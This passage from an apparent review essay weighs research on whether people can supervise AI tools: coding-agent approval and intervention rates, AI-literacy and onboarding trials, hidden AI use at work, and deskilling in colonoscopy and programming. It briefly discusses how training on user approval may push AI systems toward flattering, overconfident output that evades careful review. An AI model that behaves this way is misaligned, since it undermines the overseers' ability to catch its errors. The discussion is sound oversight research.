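Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. A software background mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

More knowledgeable users also had more to check. An expert's typical request led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

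The link between knowledge and success is plausible, but the method may exaggerate it. Claude inferred users' expertise partly from what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, then judged success from the same transcript. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and also gets passed tests that count as evidence of success. Verified success relies partly on the shortcut the interviewed developers used, and a program with a silent defect could easily qualify.

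A company's usage records can reveal patterns across hundreds of thousands of people, which 17 interviews can't. They show what people typed, approved and stopped, but not whether anyone used the finished program, whether it later failed, or whether a colleague checked it elsewhere. Outsiders can't inspect the transcripts, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers mostly can't either, so everyone has to rely on an AI system's classification of them. The records also cover only one company's customers.

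### Approving or stepping in

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers now design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to judge an agent's steps while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, reasons and results faster than anyone can review them. Repeated requests for approval encourage quick, habitual answers. Users' skills also fade for lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

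Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to examine critically. The researchers cite work on related problems, such as AI systems that flatter their users, but do not show that the whole loop has occurred.

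Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's experience with search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that reading these takes the same attention that long sessions wear down. They want agents to group related actions for a single review and to stop for explicit verification before consequential ones. They also want employers to provide breaks and rotate the work.

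Anthropic took a more optimistic view six months earlier, in its February study of agent autonomy. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company therefore warns policymakers against requiring approval of every action.

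The change in behaviour is real, but it is weak evidence of good supervision. Someone who approves each action can object when asked, so they have less reason to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

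Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A drop in interruptions could therefore mean either that the supervisor has stopped paying attention or that the agent has improved.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic more than their conclusions suggest. Both doubt that constant approval requests keep people alert, and favour automatic checks that leave people the decisions that need judgement. They differ over whether someone who lets an agent run will notice trouble in time. The interviews with developers give some reason to doubt it, since most of those interviewed never actively followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. A person also can't step in fast enough to stop a single command that deletes a database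 in a few seconds, so intervention can work only where access rights already prevent that kind of damage.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how well people step in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording whether people detect a problem, how good their intervention is, how much time and mental effort it takes, and how well they recover. An employer could plant a known error in an agent's work and see whether the supervisor stops it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest such tests, but warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the results in performance reviews, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to score well on it.

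## Can these skills be taught?

An employer who wants better supervisors might start by sending them on a course in AI literacy, which means general knowledge of how AI works, what it can do and how it fails. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term. Sceptics often cite a trial in which physicians who had taken such a course still did worse when ChatGPT gave them bad advice.

### Forty-four trained physicians

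*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

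In AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three reviewers marked the physicians' answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
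| Score for the final choice of diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores cover all six cases, but the second group was offered bad advice in only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group may never have seen an error. The loss was probably even larger among those who did.

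The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 20, the course prevented some of the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, because they distrusted ChatGPT and ignored it, the course made things worse. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to test both trained and untrained physicians, giving some in each group sound advice and others flawed advice. The later trial of traffic-light warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

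An exercise for medical students has the same gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 less accurate and 94 stayed the same. The weakest students gained most, partly because students who already had the right answer had little room to improve.

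Students whose answers got better and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the others did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But a student who gave up the right diagnosis because of the chatbot was correct to call it influential. Asking students whether the AI had made their answers better or worse would have tested the point more directly. Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with teachers afterwards, which would at least tell the 26 students what had happened.

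### A lesson compared with no lesson

Researchers were already studying short lessons before ChatGPT appeared. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how lessons on machine learning affect ordinary people's reliance on a model. A more recent experiment used chatbots, but its participants were teenagers.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended each solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Every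 problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 27.9% | 59.2% |

If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, these figures give a d′ of about 0.4 without the workshop and 0.6 with it. The workshop group also rejected more prompts of both kinds. Clerc and colleagues' own test did not establish that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from poor ones, so greater suspicion of all prompts could explain much of this result. The follow-up questions are stronger evidence that the workshop changed behaviour. The workshop group's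 judgements of the chatbot's answers also tracked prompt quality more closely, and their final answers were modestly better.

The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils in the workshop also practised almost exactly the skill the test measured, though on other subjects. The study is still better evidence about teaching than the trial in Pakistan, because it had a comparison group of pupils who had no lesson.

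Before the test, pupils filled in questionnaires about their view of AI and their awareness of their own thinking. Neither score reliably predicted how they dealt with the chatbot or how well they did.

### More knowledge, worse self-assessment

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they like it. But it fits the experiment by Rismani and colleagues in which people who learned how a writing assistant worked tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions.

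People can also know the relevant facts and not use them. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed wrong recommendations from a machine-learning system on a task they could usually do alone. They had information indicating that the system's confidence was very low, and the expertise to understand it. The study used online scenarios with no real consequences, which may have made participants less careful.

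*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of 249 people, found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on AI advice. A lesson on how often AI is wrong could give such people another reason to ignore good advice. They might benefit more from comparing their own results with the system's, but a general course can't provide that comparison.

### Teaching where one system fails

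A different kind of teaching, often called onboarding, prepares people to work with one system. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built lessons for people who had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. An image-recognition model gave its answer, marked where it detected a light and showed its confidence.

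The researchers first recorded when people chose to use the model's answer. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs on which those choices reduced accuracy the most, which aren't necessarily the groups on which the model is weakest. Suppose people usually ignore the model on night-time photographs of empty motorways and get 70 out of 100 right, while the model gets 90. Teaching them to use the model's answer on these photographs could gain them 20 more correct answers.

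A language model then described each group in words. Its first description of one group, "highway during the night", also matched photographs outside the group. After the algorithm supplied counterexamples, the model changed the description to a clear and uncongested highway at night.

In each lesson, the learner judged one photograph while seeing the model's answer, then found out whether their own answer and the model's were correct. Finally, the learner saw the description of the group, more photographs from it, how accurate people and the model were on it, and advice to use or ignore the model. Learners later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

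An earlier version, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), asked people to work out the patterns from examples themselves. Only about half described them correctly, and those people performed better than the rest.

The 2023 experiment tested the new lessons on traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions, for which GPT-3.5 gave the advice. The table shows average accuracy.

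| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, "use" or "ignore" advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

All participants, including those without lessons, saw a card with basic facts about the AI. For traffic lights, the card listed the model's accuracy as 90% when a photograph contained more than five lights and 62% when it contained one to four. So the lessons added about five points for traffic lights beyond whatever participants had learned from the card, and nothing for the exam questions.

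The researchers also tried simpler lessons, which used groups found by another method and left out the third step. People who took them scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the content of their own lessons mattered, not just practice at the task. But with about 50 people in each group, the gap between 80.4% and 82.6% could be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for some of the gain.

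They suggest that the lessons failed for exam questions because the AI was far better than the people and because its explanations often admitted uncertainty already. Another, simpler reason may be that someone who learns that the AI is weak at law still needs to know some law to choose a better answer.

### Knowing that it is wrong, and knowing what is right

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested on-screen warnings instead of lessons. They asked 225 people to judge 30 items each, by spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images or identifying birds. Some had no AI, and others had a simulated one that the researchers described as 90% accurate, but it was right only 40% or 20% of the time on two small groups of items. Some of those with the AI saw a warning on these items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for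 this type of instance".

People who saw the warnings did better than people without AI, by roughly 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. On satellite images there was no clear difference, since people already got about 90% right alone. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the AI. Among people who had the same AI, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw the warnings and those who didn't on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

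The warning did not significantly improve people's accuracy on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, although the AI was right about only one in five of them. Every review was either genuine or fake, so people could have been right four times in five by doing the opposite of what the AI advised. The warning did help with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People without AI could tell the birds apart, those who saw only the AI's answer were misled by it, and those who also saw the warning did about as well as those without AI.

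The warning worked where people could look at the bird and judge for themselves. An insurer that tells its claims handlers "the score is unreliable for flood damage" should likewise expect to help those who know what flood damage looks like, but may only worry the others.

It is harder to teach people the subject through the system's patterns. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), tutorials based on a model taught people which features suggested that a review was fake. Participants found the training useful but couldn't see why those features mattered. People who memorise a cue without knowing the reason for it can't tell when it no longer applies.

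These experiments used simulated AI, an image-recognition method from 2015, and GPT-3.5, and no one appears to have replicated the lessons with current models. Newer models make fewer errors, so researchers would need many more examples to find a pattern in the errors. A lesson about a rare failure would also change fewer decisions. Onboarding is probably most promising for a system like the fraud model, which has one narrow job and a long record of checked cases.

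### Learning from colleagues, and hiding the AI

Most workplaces don't have an algorithm that writes lessons, but people there might learn from their colleagues. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professionals who used generative AI at work at least once a week, including an accountant, a trainee solicitor and a software engineer. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025.

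Colleagues mainly showed them what the tools could be used for. One software architect discovered in a weekly meeting that others were having AI write tests for their code, an idea that "hadn't occurred" to him. A copywriter said a team finds out what a tool is bad at much faster if several people try it and compare results. The accountant checked the AI's answers with senior colleagues.

Some people learned the limits of AI tools mostly by using them. One data analyst was amazed by how quickly ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet formulas, until she ran them and found that some were wrong. A broken formula is often obvious within seconds, unlike a wrong fraud score.

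The interviewees also hid their use of AI, which limits what colleagues can learn. The trainee solicitor expected older colleagues to look down on it. A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because her employer's AI policy was still a draft. She said that "everyone uses AI in one way or another, but no one is saying it". Others thought nobody was interested in how they got their results.

Some people were proud of leaving no sign of AI in their work. They cut words such as "delve", rewrote bland passages and corrected what the AI had misunderstood about their company. Xia and colleagues point out that this editing is partly quality control, and that people also saw it as proof of their expertise. One man used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. Because she didn't know he had used AI, she learned nothing about the tool and had no reason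 to give the formula the extra checks that AI output may need.

If a writer removes the telltale style of AI but leaves in a false figure, the reviewer loses a useful reason for suspicion. The organisation also learns less about where its tools fail, because people who hide their use of AI can't easily report its mistakes.

Nineteen interviews can't show how common hiding is, and Xia and colleagues excluded people whose employers banned AI, though those people probably have even more to hide. But some remedies take little effort. An employer can finish its policy, and a team leader can set aside ten minutes a week for people to describe an AI error they caught or missed. Managers can't punish people for mentioning missed errors if they want to hear about them.

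### What lasts, and what an update changes

The three kinds of teaching cover different things, and researchers have hardly tested how long any of them lasts.

| | General AI literacy | Onboarding to one system | Repeated practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | Why AI fails and how to question it | Which of this system's outputs to doubt | How this system fails, and how well they catch it |
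| Longest delay tested | Two days, in Clerc and colleagues' study | None, since the test followed the lessons | None, since practice and test were one session |
| After a model update | Mostly still true | May be wrong until someone rewrites it | Out of date until people have seen enough new errors |

General lessons are the most likely to stay true after an AI system is updated because they are the least specific. A fluent answer can still be false, but knowing this doesn't help a claims handler decide which of the day's 80 scores to double-check.

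Onboarding can teach people when to rely on an AI system, but an update can make those lessons wrong. People who had learned to ignore the traffic-light model on photographs with one to four lights would make unnecessary mistakes if an update raised its accuracy on those photographs from 62% to 90%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their analysis on each new version and show users the revised descriptions. Revising an on-screen warning is easier than revising a lesson, because users don't have to remember that the old advice no longer applies.

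Practice can keep people's skills current as a system changes, but only if they find out whether their judgments were right. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three experiments on what people do without that information. Participants judged a model by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. This is a reasonable guide for people who are usually right when confident, but people with a confident misconception will think highly of a model that shares it.

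Feedback seems to help. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the warnings became more accurate over the 30 items on reviews and birds, though this finding was exploratory. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, but feedback was only one possible reason.

An insurer could test its own training at little extra cost by training a randomly chosen half of its claims handlers in January and the rest in July. In February and again in June, all the handlers would review the same set of old claims, some with wrong AI scores and some with correct scores that look odd. The February test would show whether the training had helped handlers catch errors without making them reject good scores, and the June test would show whether the effect had lasted. If the vendor updated the model in April, the insurer would need new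 claims for the June test, scored by the new version.

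## Does working with AI wear away the skills needed to supervise it?

Several things can leave a claims office without people who recognise a dishonest claim. Bainbridge worried that experienced operators would lose their skill once a machine did the work. A new claims handler who has never seen a claim without a score may not acquire the skill at all. Another handler may still have it but rarely use it, because the score is usually right and the queue is long.

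When one of them misses a fraud, the employer can't tell from the file which of these has happened, though the remedies differ. Practice may restore a faded skill, a new handler needs teaching, and the third handler needs time or a reason to use what they know. To tell the cases apart, someone has to take the AI away and see what the handler can do. A handler who still has the skill should soon do as well as before, while one who has lost it will do worse at first but should relearn faster than a beginner.

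### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma (a potentially precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% (226 of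 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this.

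The patients also differed. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection fell most at the clinic with the highest starting rate, dropping about 12 points from 39.7%, which could happen if that starting rate was partly luck.

When the AI was on, doctors at the four clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of this software may exaggerate its benefit because the doctors in the unaided group have become worse at finding adenomas. But a simpler explanation would also fit the figure. Adenomas may have been rarer or harder to find in the second period, whether the AI was on or off.

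In a later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 doctors over 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable.

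| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Later unaided detection | When the later measurement took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI's removal |
| Norwegian, less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI's removal |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of roughly five points, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss.

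Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop was real but lasted only while the doctors used AI in their other examinations. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes this less likely. It followed a single centre for three years, where AI also stayed in regular use, in half of the examination rooms, and unaided detection did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study left out beginners.

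On this evidence, AI may have made experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas without its help, but nobody has established that it did. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, likewise calls such findings a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect.

When a whole office relies on software for years, its staff can lose a skill without anyone noticing. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a case study by Rinta-Kahila and others of a company whose accounting software handled one process automatically. The company did not discover that its accountants could no longer carry out the process until it switched to a less automated package and they had to do the work themselves. The case covers only one company, and the software was not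 necessarily AI.

### Holding a skill without using it

If the drop in Poland was real but would have vanished once the AI was gone, the doctors probably still had the skill and may have looked less carefully because they were used to AI help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) detected less when they expected AI support.

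Programmers also report using some skills less with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey comparing programming with and without AI, developers said that with AI they spent less time searching documentation, stepping through code with a debugger and talking problems over with colleagues. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. However, they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as often as before.

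These answers describe developers' habits and don't measure the skills they still have. A developer who hasn't opened a debugger for six months may need only a few minutes to get used to it again. The more immediate danger for a supervisor is losing track of what the code is for, because someone who has forgotten a requirement can't notice that it is missing from the code.

### Learning with and without AI

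There is stronger evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half could also ask a chat assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

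The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still substantial. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI had more errors to deal with. They typically ran into three, while participants with AI typically ran into one. People had to learn how Trio works to fix some of these errors. For example, one warning appears when a program sets up an operation but never waits for it to run, and a programmer has to understand the difference between those two steps to fix it.

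This matters for supervision because people who check AI-written code have to diagnose its errors. But the quiz tested knowledge of Trio, not whether people could catch an AI's mistakes, and the comparison between question types was exploratory.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
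|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

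Participants in the last three rows learned about as much as people without AI, or more. But they chose their own approach, so the most curious people may have just asked more questions. The 86% figure also comes from two people. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, which suggests that spending longer on a task doesn't help unless people use the time to think about it.

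The programmers had been told to work as fast as possible, and none needed Trio for their job. People with a reason to learn it might have used the assistant differently. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. So even experienced programmers can fail to learn something new when they use an assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents that do the whole task, but they did not test any.

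AI also helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors find polyps, but they did not measurably learn to find more on their own. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Once they stopped using it, they did about as well as at the start, after adjusting for how many examinations each doctor contributed.

Trainees can also lose practice because their seniors no longer need their help. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), the organisational researcher Matthew Beane studied how surgeons learn to operate with robots. In open surgery, a surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take on more of the operation as they improve. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console, so the trainee mostly watches. Only a minority of trainees became competent. Those who did had specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed outside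 the operating theatre, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, sometimes against the rules.

Those robots carried out the surgeon's movements and made no decisions, so Beane's study is not evidence about AI. But the same thing could happen in a claims office. A senior handler who once gave simple claims to a junior, and talked through the mistakes afterwards, can now give them to an AI agent. The senior loses nothing, but the junior misses the practice that juniors used to get on their way to becoming senior handlers.

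### A theory of where learning survives

*From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* (Varone, Bolici and Crowston, 2026) offers a theory of when people learn from work they do with AI. It divides the work into four steps, which a disputed flood-damage claim can illustrate.

*Framing* means deciding what the problem is. The handler decides that the claim depends on whether the flood caused the damage. *Prompting* means giving the AI its task, here to compare the garage's report with the customer's account. *Interpreting* means working out what the output means for this case. If the AI answers that the rust is too old to have come from last week's flood, the handler has to decide whether that affects the whole claim or only one part of the car. *Verifying* means testing the output, perhaps by asking the garage for photographs of the rust.

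Varone and colleagues call verification the "developmental bottleneck". People learn by finding out why something didn't fit their expectations, but a fluent answer hides the mismatch. A claims handler who asks for the photographs may discover that the AI was wrong about the rust, or that they were wrong themselves. Accepting the answer without checking settles the claim just as well if the AI was right, but teaches the handler very little.

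Active checking should help people develop and keep expertise, and it should most help those of intermediate skill, who can sense that something is wrong but can't always say what. People will probably check more when their employer rewards accuracy and sets aside time for checking.

Researchers have yet to test these propositions. Varone and colleagues report early interviews with 16 university staff and students who write research software with AI. Nearly all mentioned the importance of checking, but one looked at the code only when "my results don't pass a sniff test". The interviews show that people differ in how much they check, but they don't show whether people learn from checking. Experts also find checking easier, so a study that found better skills among careful checkers would not show whether the skills or the checking came first. Researchers could instead assign some workers to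 check thoroughly and test everyone's unaided work months later.

Shen and Tamkin's results only partly fit the theory. The lowest-scoring participants repeatedly asked the AI to do their checking, so people seem to learn from checking only when they do it themselves. But participants who asked only about concepts learned well, even though they mostly had no AI-written code to verify. People may still learn from any step in which they do the difficult thinking, including framing the problem and attempting a solution.

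Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reaches a similar view after reviewing a wider set of trials. Fan cautions that researchers have randomised the kind of help people receive but not how much of the thinking they do themselves. Companies' usage records cannot settle the question either, because they don't show what people can do without AI.

### Reasons to worry less

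Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct syntax errors with an AI or a web search. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like skill loss may be "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer needs to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this shift to those brought by calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

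That condition is hard to meet, because someone has to work out which abilities those are. A useful test is whether an error would be noticed without the skill. A handler can safely forget how to add up a repair bill if other software checks the total. But the handler still needs to know roughly what a bumper costs, because there may be nothing else on the screen to reveal an inflated price.

Automation can also make a job more skilled. Crowston and Bolici recall an automated paper mill where production workers came to control more of the process and took over some of their managers' work.

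AI can also teach, if it leaves the learner some of the work. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and others with about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. In a smaller trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant improved unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

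Supervising AI is itself practice in some of the skills it requires. A claims handler who investigates doubtful scores gets better at doing so, but may get no practice at noticing fraud in claims the system rates as safe. *Looks Fine to Me* found that frequent users of agents were no better at checking. Supervision probably maintains skill only if the supervisor regularly works through cases and finds out whether they were right.

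### Practising without the AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose "AI-off practice", in which doctors regularly work without the system or practise without it on a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Both ideas are reasonable, but the Polish study casts some doubt on the first. Its doctors already did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if their skill really declined, it did so despite a great deal of unaided work.

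Working without AI may also harm the people it would have helped. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at those that did not. If the devices caused the difference, a hospital that switched them off for 100 patients would find adenomas in about five fewer people.

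Routine results are a poor way to notice one person's decline. If a doctor's true detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 examinations from before the fall and 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change statistically. The Polish doctors averaged 42 examinations each in the first period. A simulator or a set of recorded cases with known answers can include many more adenomas than a normal week does, and missing one harms nobody. As with planted errors, the cases have to resemble real ones.

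Practice cases also allow feedback, which ordinary unaided work often lacks. In a trial by Kumar and others that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. Empathic communication is a very different skill from catching errors, but the trial shows that an AI can coach learners without doing the work for them.

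People who answer before seeing the AI's advice practise on every case and still get its help. But the short experiments on this kind of cognitive forcing provide little evidence about whether it preserves skill over months. Beginners may also need more than an instruction to think for themselves. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and others in which about 12% of students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work, compared with 27.5% of those who also received direct advice.

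Researchers disagree about what trainees should do. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to less experienced doctors first, including trainees, because it raised their detection most. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI so that trainees develop their own way of searching. Using AI helps trainees' current patients, while practising without it helps the patients they will see when the AI fails. A trainee could do both by inspecting a stretch of bowel unaided and then again with the AI on. They would learn at once what they had missed, and the patient would still benefit from the AI, but the examination would take longer.

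## What do designers and managers need to be able to do?

Training and practice can help a claims handler catch a wrong fraud score, but designers and managers largely decide how much skill that takes. Suppose the model is unreliable on flood-damaged cars. If the designer never finds this out, handlers have to discover the pattern from whatever feedback they get. If the designer finds it and puts a warning on the screen, handlers only need to recognize flood damage. If a manager sends all flood claims unscored to a specialist, most handlers need neither skill. The manager also decides how much time handlers have to check scores.

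### Misreading the diagnostic tools

To find a weakness like this, designers often use tools that show which inputs a model relies on. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists interpreted the output of two such tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). One was a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to read directly because it fits a curve for each input and adds up the results. The other was SHAP, which estimates each input's influence on a more complex model's predictions.

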